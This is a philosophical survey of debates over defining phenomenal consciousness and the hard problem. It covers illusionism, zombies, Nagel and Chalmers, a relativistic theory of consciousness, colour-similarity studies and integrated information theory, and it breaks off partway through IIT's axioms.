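Schwitzgebel was responding to *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016). Frankish, an illusionist, answers the hard problem by arguing that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Schwitzgebel reads him as posing a dilemma for those who believe in it. If they use an inflated concept, on which experiences have feels that are ineffable, private, known infallibly or beyond physical explanation, then probably nothing satisfies it. If they remove all these features, the concept may no longer pick out phenomenal consciousness.

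To show what might be left, Frankish introduces "quasi-phenomenal" properties. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property typically makes introspection represent an experience as having a reddish feel, though the property itself has no feel. Frankish thinks calling this phenomenal consciousness would be misleading, just as it would be misleading to say that psychokinesis is real if people can only create the illusion of moving objects with their minds. He challenges his opponents to find a stronger concept that physical science could still explain, and he doubts there is one.

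Schwitzgebel intends his definition to suit every theory of consciousness. It doesn't require experience to be private, ineffable or non-physical, and he suspects that all three are false as general claims about experience. It also doesn't reduce consciousness to a tendency to make judgements about one's own experience, since we can wonder whether snails are conscious even though they presumably make no such judgements.

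In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to commentators, Frankish accepts the definition but denies that it meets his challenge. He thinks Schwitzgebel has identified a "neutral explanandum", something to be explained that both sides can agree exists. Illusionists never denied that people have the states on the positive list, or that these states share a feature. They say the shared feature is whatever disposes people to judge that the states have phenomenal properties. Frankish thinks a substantive concept of those properties comes from a "language game" in which people attend to the smell of coffee, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine beings that function like us without experience, and add theoretical claims about privacy and ineffability. Schwitzgebel's definition involves only part of this game.

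Frankish is right that the definition doesn't refute illusionism, but if it was meant to be neutral, his reply counts in its favour, because a definition that suits every theory must be one that illusionists can accept. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, says it remains unclear why the definition isn't substantive, and accuses illusionists of inflating the concept of consciousness in order to explode it. He compares them to someone who argues that there are no heroes because heroes must be ethically flawless and nobody is. Similarly, many people had thought of the Earth as the motionless centre of the universe, but when Copernicus showed that it moves, he did not show that it doesn't exist.

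This style of argument is sometimes sound. Schwitzgebel accepts it for ghosts, since nothing material would count as a ghost. He conjectures that consciousness is more like heroism, because most philosophers who make dubious claims about consciousness would give up those claims before they stopped believing that it exists. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about philosophers, and an illusionist could reply that they would be keeping only the word "consciousness".

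In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) argues that the whole dispute is about words. On Niikawa's basic definition, a state is phenomenally conscious if there is some way its subject feels in virtue of being in it. Niikawa then considers what people might add to this definition, and whether anyone could reasonably doubt that any state fits the expanded version.

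| Addition to the basic definition | Is there good reason to doubt that anything fits? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| The feeling is what a person picks out by attending inwardly | No |
| The feeling differs from every physical and functional property | Yes |
| The feeling *seems* to differ from them | No |
| The feelings include experienced colours, tastes and smells | No |
| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes |
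| Anyone who seems to feel something does feel something | Only if the definition also includes one of the doubtful additions |

Few philosophers now want to define phenomenal consciousness as ineffable or private. Niikawa therefore concludes that illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether to define it as different from physical and functional properties. Illusionists define it this way and deny that it exists. Their opponents, who leave this difference out of the definition, find the denial absurd.

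This explains why each side finds the other baffling, but it probably doesn't cover everything they disagree about. Frankish denies that experiences have qualitative properties "whether physical or non-physical", so dropping the requirement that they be non-physical would not satisfy him. He also uses the word "experience" for the output of sensory systems, whether or not it feels like anything. An illusionist and an opponent could both say "I feel something when I have a headache" and mean different things by "feel".

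### The beetle in the box

Schwitzgebel asks readers to attend to things that, on the usual view, only they can observe. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a community where everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look inside anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If "beetle" still had a use in their language, it could not name what was in the box, because people would use the word the same way whatever was there.

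Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that a word such as "pain" gets its meaning when each speaker privately attaches it to an inner object, not denying that people have sensations. If "consciousness" got its meaning through such private attachment, readers who followed Schwitzgebel's instructions could all agree that they had found the obvious feature even if they had found different ones.

Niikawa follows the philosopher Irwin Goldstein in replying that pointing inwards need not be private. Suppose a man groans and holds the right side of his head, and a friend tells him that he has a migraine. The friend relies on what anyone could see and hear, and the man learns a word for what he feels. Many of Schwitzgebel's examples work like this, since other people can recognise a near-accident or a sip of a drink. This explains how people learn to use the words in the same way, but not how they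 know that they feel the same things. Schwitzgebel sets this scepticism aside and counts other people's experiences among the positive examples. Hardly anyone would object in the case of adults, but for the newborn with the pricked heel, whether she belongs on the list is closer to the question that people wanted to answer.

### Might there be nothing to discover?

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that definitions like these are too vague for anyone to discover which things are conscious. The argument runs roughly as follows:

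1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like", are imprecise.
2. Questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?" presuppose that there is a precise answer.
3. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could say, of the vast majority of things, whether and how far they have it.
4. Nobody could do this with an imprecisely defined property.
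5. Therefore consciousness, understood as a property that various things have or lack, does not exist.

Anthis does not deny that a person can refer to her own experience, but sees a problem when she extends the word "conscious" to other things. Suppose someone draws several shapes, points to one and says "That is a baltad", with no rule in mind. Nobody could discover which other shapes were baltads, however many examples they saw. They could only decide what the word should mean, as Anthis thinks biologists must do when asked whether a virus is alive.

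The most questionable step is the third. Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness do not exist in this sense either, and suggests that readers who dislike the definition of existence can instead conclude that consciousness is vaguer than people assume. That conclusion is easier to believe but less worrying. "Bald" is vague, so there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but a man with no hair certainly is. Likewise, there might be no fact about whether a snail is conscious, even if a woman with toothache clearly is.

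The baltad example also assumes that the person drawing the shapes has no shared feature in mind. In Schwitzgebel's competing example, a learner sees a pink pen, a pink shirt and pictures of cherry blossom, along with some things that are orange or pale blue. The learner will soon use "pink" much as everyone else does, because the pink things obviously look alike. Whether consciousness is more like pinkness or baltadness depends on what the examples have in common. Anthis considers a case in which scientists find a brain circuit that all conscious adults share, people say that all feeling vanishes when it is switched off, and artificial systems report experience only when they have the circuit. Anthis concedes that the vagueness would then matter little in practice, but thinks such a discovery extremely unlikely. That is a prediction about brains and machines, and analyzing the word "consciousness"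 cannot show whether it is correct.

### Does unity belong in the definition?

The examples say nothing about whether a person's experiences must be unified. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel treats unity as one of ten features that might be essential to consciousness, meaning that they are necessarily present whenever consciousness is:

1. **Luminosity:** whoever has an experience knows about it, or could.
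2. **Subjectivity:** every experience involves a sense of oneself as having it.
3. **Unity:** all the experiences a subject has at one moment belong to a larger experience that contains them.
4. **Access:** every experience is available for reasoning, planning, report or memory.
5. **Intentionality:** every experience is about something or directed at something.
6. **Flexible integration:** every experience could interact with the rest of the mind in flexible ways, and not merely trigger a reflex.
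7. **Determinacy:** a state is either experienced or not, with no borderline cases.
8. **Wonderfulness:** consciousness appears, perhaps wrongly, to be irreducible to anything physical or functional.
9. **Specious presence:** every experience seems to last a short while, never just an instant.
10. **Privacy:** only the one who has an experience can know it directly.

The eighth feature is stronger than the wonderfulness condition of 2016, which asked only that people be able to wonder.

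Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection can show any of these to be essential, since people can inspect only their own experiences and often disagree about them. Analyzing the concept of consciousness might show it, just as the concept of a bachelor shows that all bachelors are unmarried. David Rosenthal's case for higher-order theory can look like an argument of this kind, because it starts from the premise that conscious states are states we are conscious of being in. Schwitzgebel replies that this premise, even if true, isn't true by definition, because it uses "conscious" in two senses. To be conscious *of* a state is to know something about it, whereas a conscious state is one that the subject experiences.

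Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, argued that mental states have intentionality, meaning that they are about something, by going through kinds of mental state. For example, people who judge or love are judging or loving something. Critics cite general happiness as a counterexample because it seems to have no object. Brentano answered that such feelings are about themselves. Schwitzgebel points out that even if Brentano was right, a survey of human mental states cannot show what every possible mind must be like.

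His own argument against building unity into the concept of consciousness is that the addition isn't redundant. "Rectangle with four sides" is the same concept as "rectangle", because "with four sides" adds nothing. "Consciousness-with-unity" appears to add something to "consciousness", so they are different concepts, and the examples most naturally pick out the simpler one. He suggests that people think otherwise because they have considered only unified cases, just as someone who knew only Euclidean geometry might suppose that a rectangle's opposite sides must be parallel, although in other geometries they need not be.

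Schwitzgebel calls this argument "hardly conclusive", and he is right, because the test detects only obvious redundancy. The angles of a rectangle in a Euclidean plane must add up to 360 degrees, but the phrase "rectangle whose angles add up to 360 degrees" doesn't seem redundant to someone who has never studied geometry. Unity might likewise follow from consciousness without this being obvious.

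The comparison with other geometries may even favour Schwitzgebel's opponents. On a sphere, or in the saddle-like space of hyperbolic geometry, no four-sided figure with straight sides has four right angles. Geometers who speak of rectangles there mean figures with four *equal* angles. If a rectangle must have right angles, as Schwitzgebel's 2016 definition required, its opposite sides must also be parallel, though this takes some proving.

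A better reply for defenders of unity is that unity is a relation among experiences, so a single taste or pain could neither display it nor lack it. By listing experiences one at a time, Schwitzgebel assumes that they are the basic items and that combining them is a further matter. If total experiences are basic instead, as Bayne and Chalmers speculated, anyone who notices a pain is picking out part of a whole, and to be conscious at all is to have such a whole. The words "with unity" would then be redundant, though not obviously so.

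This reply explains how unity could be essential without showing that it is. People find disunified experience hard to imagine, but Schwitzgebel compares them to a ten-year-old who denies that the square root of −1 could be a number because nobody can count that many beans. He suggests looking instead at how minds are built. If an animal's thinking is only partly unified, as an octopus's may be, perhaps its consciousness is too.

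People who think consciousness is necessarily unified lose nothing if its definition leaves unity out. Children learn the word "triangle" without knowing that the angles must add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, if consciousness must be unified, defenders of this view can prove it later, after they and their opponents have agreed on which phenomenon they are discussing.

### One kind of consciousness or two

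Some researchers want the definition of consciousness to include access. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argue that phenomenal and access consciousness are two necessary conditions for consciousness, and that Block was wrong to treat them as two types. The brain must encode information in a format that *could* be experienced, and other brain systems must take it up, so that it can have at least some influence on thought or behaviour. Information that meets only one condition is unconscious. On this view, the sceptic is right that the man in Block's pneumatic drill example did not experience the noise before noon.

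Mudrik and colleagues hope to reconcile two families of theories. Defenders of sensory theories, including IIT, look for consciousness in how the brain organises perceptual content, while defenders of cognitive theories, including GNWT, look for it in how other systems use that content. Two theories of colour vision, one based on three kinds of receptor and the other on pairs of opposing colours, competed until researchers found that each described a different stage of the process. Mudrik and colleagues think something similar may be true of consciousness, so they would rather compare theories of content with each other, and theories of access with each other.

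Mudrik and colleagues also distinguish access from report. Memory and language may limit what people can say without limiting what they have access to. Sperling's observers could therefore have been right that they saw more letters than they could write down. In their view, people can experience more than they report, but not more than they access.

Phillips (*In defense of a distinction*, 2026) replies that talk of conditions changes nothing, since Block can easily restate his distinction in those terms by saying that a state could meet the condition for experience without meeting the condition for access. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ, so Phillips asks what the confusion is. They do say that information with no possible influence on behaviour would be unconscious, but Block never needed such an extreme case, because the noise of the drill might make the man raise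 his voice before he could reason about it or mention it.

Phillips also argues that they have changed the subject. Their phenomenal condition concerns what makes an experience feel one way and not another, and their access condition concerns what makes it an experience at all. This distinction differs from Block's, and the philosopher Uriah Kriegel had already drawn it, using the terms "qualitative character" and "subjective character". If "phenomenal" now refers only to content that could be experienced, researchers will need another word for content that a person actually experiences without access, even if no such content ever occurs.

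Mudrik and colleagues insist that their proposal is "not merely semantic", but that is true of only part of the proposal. Researchers can look for one mechanism that organises content and another that makes it available, and they could succeed whatever anyone means by "consciousness". Phillips objects to the definition, which he calls "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because it requires Block and the defenders of sensory theories to concede the point in dispute. A researcher who merely suspects that all experience involves access can look for exceptions and might find one. If she adopts the new definition, she never will, because anything experienced without access would count as unconscious.

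## The hard problem and the gap between first-person and third-person viewpoints

Agreeing on what "consciousness" refers to would not explain why anything is conscious. Suppose a neuroscientist had a complete record of the newborn's nervous system activity when the nurse pricked her heel. The neuroscientist could use it to explain the baby's cry and the jerk of her foot. Many philosophers think the neuroscientist still could not work out from the record why the prick hurt, or even whether it did. Explaining why such activity is accompanied by experience is the hard problem, and two arguments did the most to make it famous. Nagel argued in his essay on bats that objective description moves away from any particular point of view, while experience is tied to one. Chalmers (1995) argued in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* that physical accounts explain only structure and function.

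### Points of view

People first knew lightning as a flash, but physicists explain it as an electrical discharge and set aside how it looks as an effect on human minds. A Martian with no sense of sight could understand their explanation as well as anyone. Nagel thinks successful scientific explanations follow this pattern. Investigators get closer to the thing itself as they rely less on the senses of their own species. This works for lightning because it exists apart from how it looks to anyone.

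He argues that nobody can treat experience in this way:

1. An objective account describes a thing in terms that creatures with quite different senses could understand.
2. Only a creature that can take up the bat's point of view, or one much like it, can understand what the bat's experience is like.
3. The bat's point of view is more than a means of observing its experience, because nothing of what it is like to be a bat would remain without it.
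4. So a more objective account of the experience leads away from its nature.

The point of view here belongs to a type of creature rather than to one individual. Nagel still thinks that some people's experience is inaccessible to him, such as that of someone deaf and blind from birth.

Nagel concludes that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, could be true. Readers sometimes take his argument as a refutation of physicalism, which is a stronger claim. An ancient Greek who was told that matter is energy would have heard something true, but could not have understood it without modern physics. People can even have evidence for a claim they do not understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. He has reason to believe that the butterfly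 was once the caterpillar, even though he does not understand how that could be.

The weaker conclusion is the right one, because the second step concerns what it takes to *understand* an experience, and a physicalist can accept it. There may be two ways of knowing about a single state, one available only to creatures that can be in it and the other to anyone with the right instruments. Nagel objects that nobody can explain how two such different ways of knowing could be about the same state.

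### Structure, function and what they leave out

Chalmers divides the questions about consciousness into easy and hard ones. The easy problems include explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, controls behaviour, reports its own states and integrates information. He expects them to take a century or two to solve, but calls them easy because researchers know they need to find a mechanism that performs each function.

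The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. His argument that physical science cannot solve it has three steps:

1. A physical account describes a system's structure and how it changes, and only further facts about structure and function follow from it.
2. Facts about experience do not follow from facts about structure and function.
3. So no purely physical account explains why there is experience.

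The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Chalmers defends by comparing experience with genes. Biologists explained the gene by finding that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who accepted this but still asked how DNA is a *gene* would have misunderstood the word. But someone who accepts a full account of how the reader's brain picks out, stores and reports the blackbird's song, and still asks why she experiences it, does not seem to have misunderstood anything.

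One objection to the hard problem is that vitalists made a similar claim about life, that no physical mechanism could account for it, and they were wrong. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction, and gave up their view once biochemists showed that they could. He grants that mechanisms perform all the functions associated with experience, but argues that experience itself still needs explaining. This difference is real but does not fully answer the objection, since a question can seem open only because the people asking it do not know enough.

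The argument also divides the problem of unity, since on Chalmers's account access unity is an easy problem and phenomenal unity is part of the hard one. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that the brain binds an object's features together when the neurons representing them fire in step, at 35 to 75 cycles a second. If correct, this theory might explain how a reader's brain joins the blackness and shape of a letter for use in memory and speech. Chalmers objects that it would not explain why the bound information is experienced.

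### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is a being physically identical to a human but with no subjective experience. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, point out that a zombie's brain scans would match ours and that it would survive just as well, because survival depends on what an organism does.

A zombie would also talk as we do. If someone asks the reader at the window and her zombie twin whether their knees ache, the same sound waves reach their ears, the same neurons fire, and the same muscles move their lips. If physical events have sufficient physical causes, both give the same answer. The twin says that her knee aches and, if pressed, insists that the ache is more than a pattern of nerve signals. Chalmers calls the inner states behind such remarks "phenomenal judgements" and defines them so that they include no feeling.

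Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. The argument requires only that they could have existed:

1. We can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
2. What we can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts alone do not settle whether there is experience.

Many physicalists reject the second step. People who know no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. In a lecture published with the bat essay in 2024, Nagel makes a similar point about the temperature and pressure of a gas at constant volume. They seem to be separate properties that happen to rise together, until one learns that both depend on the energy of the molecules. He grants that zombies involve no contradiction as we now understand the words, but suspects that our concepts of mind and body are too incomplete to reveal a necessary connection.

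If zombies are conceivable, reports are evidence of experience only for people who already assume a link between the two. The same is true of reports of unity. Suppose the reader had a physical duplicate who experienced the print, the song and the ache separately. This duplicate would still say she experienced them together, because her brain would produce the words in the same way. Someone who thinks disunified experience is incoherent will deny that such a duplicate is possible, but cannot cite the reports to prove it.

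### Experience as a physical state under a special concept

Philosophers such as Brian Loar and Christopher Hill accept a gap in our understanding but deny that there is one in nature. On their view, a person's ache is a physical state of her brain. She can think about that state in neuroscientific terms, or through a concept based on her ability to recognise the state when she is in it. Neither concept implies the other, so she can always wonder whether they refer to the same thing, even if they do.

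In a 1974 footnote, Nagel sketched an explanation of why a pain and a brain state will seem separable whether or not they are. We imagine a brain state by imagining that we see it, but we imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles the pain. We can therefore imagine either one without the other.

Chalmers objects that identifying feelings with brain states still leaves something unexplained. The principles that pair the two do not follow from the laws of physics, so these physicalists must take them as basic, much as he does. They can reply that an identity needs no explanation. Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, we don't need to explain why they were the same person. The comparison is fair up to a point, but we know that both names refer to a person, and Nagel's complaint was that we have no similar understanding of how a feeling could be a brain state.

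Chalmers later added a dilemma about whether zombies have these special concepts. If they do, the concepts cannot explain why we know something about experience that zombies do not. If they don't, the concepts depend on experience and are as hard to explain physically as experience itself. A defender can answer that the special concept of an ache contains the ache itself, so anyone who assumes that a physical duplicate could lack the concept has already assumed that the ache is not physical. This reply defends physicalism against the dilemma but gives no evidence that physicalism is true. If people would find experience mysterious even in a purely physical world, the mystery is only weak evidence that our world is not purely physical.

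### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Illusionists learn a different lesson from the talkative zombie. If physical causes are enough to make the twin insist that her ache is more than nerve signals, they are enough to make the reader insist on it too. Chalmers later introduced the name "meta-problem" for the task of explaining why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. By his own standard this is an easy problem, because it concerns judgements and reports. Illusionists such as Frankish expect that solving it will leave nothing else to solve:

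1. Brain processes fully explain why people judge that their experiences have phenomenal properties, and the explanation mentions no such properties.
2. So people would make these judgements whether or not they were true.
3. So the judgements give us no reason to believe in phenomenal properties.

Chalmers thinks this gets the order of explanation wrong. Vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain something else, so biologists could drop it when they found a better explanation, but nobody introduced pain to explain anything. DeBrota and List ask whether there can be an illusion without a conscious subject who has it. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, asks what first-person reports are evidence of if the redness of red is not real.

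Illusionists can answer all three. They use "illusion" to mean a system's misrepresentation of its own states. A phone, for example, may show a full battery when the battery is nearly flat, though there is presumably nothing it is like to be the phone. Illusionists take reports as evidence about how a system represents its own states. But they cannot easily persuade someone with toothache that she is only misrepresenting herself as being in pain.

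The argument is also weaker against physicalists than it looks. If an ache *is* a certain brain process, an explanation that includes the process also includes the ache. People would not make the same judgements without it, so the second step fails. The argument is mainly a problem for people who think experience is something extra that has no effect on what people say.

### Experience as a basic feature of the world

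Chalmers proposes to treat experience as fundamental, as physicists treat mass and charge. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and others could not derive electromagnetism from mechanics, so they added charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things. Chalmers would add experience, with laws that connect it to physical processes, a position he calls naturalistic dualism. His theory would not explain why experience exists at all, just as physics does not explain why matter exists.

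He also says that the new laws would not interfere with the physical ones, which already seem to form a closed system. The reader's ache would then play no part in making her say that her knee aches. A dualist can reply that she knows about the ache by having it, not by inferring it from her own words. That explains how she knows, but it would still be something of a coincidence that her words are true.

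Nagel's more recent proposal avoids the coincidence. He suggests that thirst and the central brain state that leads an animal to drink are the inner and outer aspects of one thing, which our present concepts describe incompletely. Thirst would then have all the effects the brain state has. Nagel calls the idea very speculative and admits that nobody yet has a concept of the underlying state.

Love asks from whose perspective anyone could confirm laws linking brain states to experiences. Chalmers concedes that conclusive public tests are impossible. He would rely on what each of us knows from our own case, on other people's reports, and on the simplicity of the resulting theory. This might be enough to choose among theories of consciousness in adults who can talk. It would help much less with newborns, who differ from us in the respects on which rival laws would disagree.

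The unity of experience is also a problem for views that treat experience as fundamental. Love argues that such views lead naturally to panpsychism, on which even basic particles have some experience. Panpsychists must then explain how countless tiny experiences combine into the reader's single field, and James's example of twelve men who each have one word of the sentence suggests how hard that is. If total experiences are basic instead, as Bayne and Chalmers speculated, nothing has to combine. But then the laws must apply to whole systems, and a theorist must say which collections of particles count as wholes.

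### Experience relative to an observer

Lahav and Neemeh think dualists and illusionists both wrongly assume that a system either has experience or lacks it regardless of who is observing. They propose that this depends on the observer's *cognitive frame of reference*, which is the perspective of a particular cognitive system. The system's dynamics and the representations it uses determine its frame. Two systems that match in both share a cognitive frame, but each still has its own first-person frame, because that also depends on where the system is.

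One theory explains why experience seems private with an example in which Alice looks at an apple while Bob examines her brain. Alice's brain contains a representation of the apple, which other parts of her brain use directly to call up memories or start a hand movement. Bob can access the representation only through his senses and instruments, which register properties such as firing rates and voltages. If he showed Alice the scan, she too would see only a picture of brain activity. According to the theory, if the representation is a phenomenal judgement, using it from within is the same thing as having the experience, while measuring it from outside shows only neural activity.

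Lahav and Neemeh also use the comparison with a moving train to diagnose the dispute over consciousness. A passenger might invent a theory that his being at rest is a private fact, and a woman on the platform might tell him that it is an illusion. Both would be treating velocity as absolute. Lahav and Neemeh argue that dualists resemble the passenger and illusionists resemble the woman.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the woman on the platform gets a definite figure for the passenger's velocity, while Bob gets no reading of Alice's experience, not even zero. Lahav and Neemeh write that Alice lacks phenomenal consciousness relative to Bob, but Bob has only failed to detect it, which is not the same as measuring its absence.

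The theory may also be less relativistic than its name suggests. A nurse who wonders whether the prick hurt the newborn is asking about the newborn's own frame, and the answer relative to that frame is the same for everyone who asks.

#### From functional duplicate to conscious system

The central argument is modelled on one of Einstein's. A skydiver in free fall (ignoring air resistance) and an astronaut drifting far from any planet both see a ball float beside them when they let go of it. Einstein concluded that no local experiment could distinguish their situations, and that the same laws therefore held in both. He predicted that gravity would shift the frequency of light by working out what happens to light in an accelerating system, and experimenters later confirmed this.

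Lahav and Neemeh apply the method to Alice and a machine called ALICE, which has the same representations, memories and dynamics as Alice but which, they suppose at first, experiences nothing:

1. Consciousness is physical, in a sense broad enough to include basic properties that physicists have not yet discovered.
2. If two observers agree about the results of all their measurements, the same physical laws hold in both their frames.
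3. Alice and ALICE agree about all their measurements, including those of their own reports and phenomenal judgements.
4. So the same laws hold for both, including any that make experience possible.
5. Alice has experiences, so ALICE has them too.

Lahav and Neemeh conclude that philosophical zombies cannot exist in a world where the relativity principle holds, and that any system that makes phenomenal judgements is conscious in its own frame of reference.

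The third step is open to doubt. If Alice's awareness of her own ache counts as a measurement, saying that ALICE gets all the same results assumes that ALICE feels an ache, which is what the argument was meant to prove. If only reports and judgements count, the two have not compared everything, because with a microscope they could discover that only one of them contains living cells.

The last step does not follow either. A magnet and a wooden copy of it obey the same laws, but only the magnet attracts iron. Likewise, Alice and ALICE could obey the same laws, and those laws could require living cells for experience. Lahav and Neemeh's broad physicalism does not exclude such laws, since they want it to cover dualism as well. Chalmers already believes that in our world a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one would be conscious. He denies only that this is true by logic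 alone, so even a successful argument would establish little that he rejects.

Lahav and Neemeh also offer a more mathematical argument. From Alice's own viewpoint, her report results from her experience *q*, so they write it as F(*q*). From outside, it results from her phenomenal judgement *j*, through the brain's language module, so they write it as L(*j*). Both describe the same report, so F(*q*) = L(*j*). They then identify F with L and *q* with *j*, adding that experiences and judgements always come in matching pairs. But two functions can give the same result without being the same function or having the same input. For example, 3² = 10 − 1, though squaring is not subtracting from ten and 3 is not 1. The matching pairs do not establish the identity either, because a dualist also expects experiences and judgements to match.

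#### Is there a rule for changing frames?

In physics, observers can translate each other's results. Suppose a child runs forward along the aisle of a moving train. If a woman on the platform measures the train's speed as *u* and the child's as *v*, she can work out the child's speed relative to the train without boarding it. At everyday speeds, it is *v* − *u*. If the train moves at 30 metres a second and the child at 33, the child is running at 3 metres a second relative to the train.

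Love argues against people who hope that relational interpretations of quantum mechanics might help with the hard problem. On these interpretations, physical states exist only relative to other systems, but the laws that relate one system's perspective to another's are the same for everyone, so the theory is still a third-person one. Love denies that any comparable rule leads from a description of neurons to an experience.

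Lahav and Neemeh provide a transformation. Their function checks whether an input is a state that the system uses for its own phenomenal judgements, and whether it is located inside that system. If so, the system measures the input directly and has the experience. Otherwise the input goes through the senses, and the system experiences only what its senses detect.

This rule specifies when a system is in the first-person position, but Bob could not use it to calculate what the apple looks like to Alice from her firing rates. Lahav and Neemeh acknowledge that their equation is only general in form because nobody has accurate equations for a cognitive system. More detailed equations would give Bob more detail about Alice's representations, but it is hard to see how they would give him anything else.

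They could reply that Bob changes frames by acquiring Alice's dynamics, just as the woman on the platform can board the train. Kromer, who doubts that anyone will ever do this, adds that running the equation on a computer would not help, because nobody would be there to have the experience. Even if Bob succeeded, he would learn what Alice's experience is like by having it, whereas the physicist's rule is useful because it lets an observer work out what someone in another frame would measure without moving to that frame.

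DeBrota and List have a different objection to any view on which facts about experience are relative. A complete list of these facts might record that "I am having Alice's experiences" is true relative to Alice's perspective, that "I am having Bob's experiences" is true relative to Bob's, and so on for everybody. Alice could read the whole list without learning which of these people she is. The objection will persuade only those who think "I am Alice" states a further fact, and most philosophers and scientists who work on consciousness do not think it does.

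#### What the theory predicts

In 2022, Lahav and Neemeh listed their theory's empirical predictions among the questions still open, and they did so again in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness (shorten version)* (2025). In the later paper, they add that knowing the exact conditions for consciousness would reveal which animal was the first to have it, when a foetus or baby becomes conscious, and which patients and AI systems are conscious. In *A new testable solution for the hard problem*, the abstract of a talk at City St George's, Lahav predicts that cognitive maps, the brain's representations of how things relate to one another, should be neural correlates of consciousness. He also predicts that with the right technology a person could experience what it is like to be someone else.

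Neither prediction would do much to test the theory. A dualist or a defender of global broadcast could also accept that cognitive maps go with consciousness. For the other prediction, suppose Bob took on Alice's brain dynamics and said he now knew what it was like to be her. Any theory in which brain processes can explain reports would predict that he would say this, and illusionists would expect it too.

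### Describing experience by its structure

Even if no formula can derive feelings from neural activity, researchers might still describe objectively how feelings relate to one another. Nagel ended his 1974 essay by proposing a project of this kind, which he called "objective phenomenology". It would describe experiences, at least in part, to creatures that could not have them. He suggested starting with humans, by looking for concepts that could explain seeing to someone blind from birth. Comparing red to the sound of a trumpet does not help. Structural features seemed more promising to him, though he expected them to leave something out. *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism* (2021) treats this project as central to his view and argues that it requires people to revise their everyday picture of the mind.

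Lahav and Neemeh recommend similar work on the experience of time. A person hearing one note of a melody is still aware of the last note and expects the next, which is why a wrong note surprises her. Lahav and Neemeh suggest that neuroscientists look for brain processes with the same pattern of holding on and anticipating.

Colour has become the best-known test case. In *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*, Genji Kawakita and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours, which form 4,278 different pairs. They pooled ratings from many people to build a table of distances between colours for each group. They then tried to match one group's colours to another's using only these distances, without colour labels.

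The method looks for the pairing that best preserves distances. Let D(i, j) be the difference between colours i and j for one group, and D′(k, l) the difference between k and l for the other. The computer searches for weights Γ, where Γ(i, k) is how strongly it pairs i with k, that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

The sum runs over all choices of i, j, k and l. If colours relate to one another in the same way in both groups, the best pairing should match each colour with itself. Pairing 93 colours at random would get one right on average.

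The computer correctly matched colours between groups with typical colour vision, pairing red with red and blue with blue. It could not align the colours of colour-blind participants with those of people with typical vision. Human colour space is asymmetrical. Dark yellow looks brown, for example, while dark blue still looks blue. If the space were perfectly symmetrical, several pairings would have fitted equally well, and the computer might not have found the correct one.

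This is evidence against an old speculation that some people might see red where others see green while all their other colours stay the same, because such a swap would change which colours look alike. But the evidence comes from pooled groups, and differences between individuals might average out. Shared colour words and habits of comparison may also influence people's ratings.

Even if two people's similarity ratings for colours matched, the colours might not look the same to them. A table of distances between towns is enough to match an unlabelled map with a labelled one, provided that the towns do not form a symmetrical pattern, but it does not show what any of the towns looks like. Likewise, every colour could look different to two people even though the relations among the colours were exactly the same for both. Chalmers accepts that studying how the visual system tells colours apart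 may explain the structure of colour experience, but points out that this takes the existence of the experience for granted. Zombies, which would behave exactly as we do but have no experience, would give the same similarity ratings.

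## Measuring unity with integrated information theory, and whether the theory can be tested

Similarity ratings alone do not show which physical systems have experiences, but defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) think they can work this out from the structure of experience. They list the features that every experience has, including unity, and ask what a physical system would need to have matching features. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as addressing the hard problem backwards. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in 2004, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out its current version.

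### Axioms and postulates

Albantakis and colleagues begin with the claim that experience exists, which they think nobody can doubt, because doubting is itself an experience. Their example of an experience is that of someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, her bed and her body. They add five axioms, properties that they believe every conceivable experience must have. They take physical existence to mean having cause-effect power, the ability to affect other things and be affected by them. So they match each axiom with a postulate about the cause-effect power of the "substrate", the set of units (neurons, for example) that an observer could manipulate.

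| Axiom | In the waking woman's case | Postulate about the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for her, not for an onlooker | Its units must affect one another, not just the outside world |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state must pick out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration | She does not experience the left side of the room separately from the right | It must do this as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not |
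| Exclusion | Her experience takes in the scene before her, neither half of it nor the wall behind her head as well | It must consist of one definite set of units, at one definite scale |
| Composition | It contains distinct things (wall, bed, body) and relations between them | Subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

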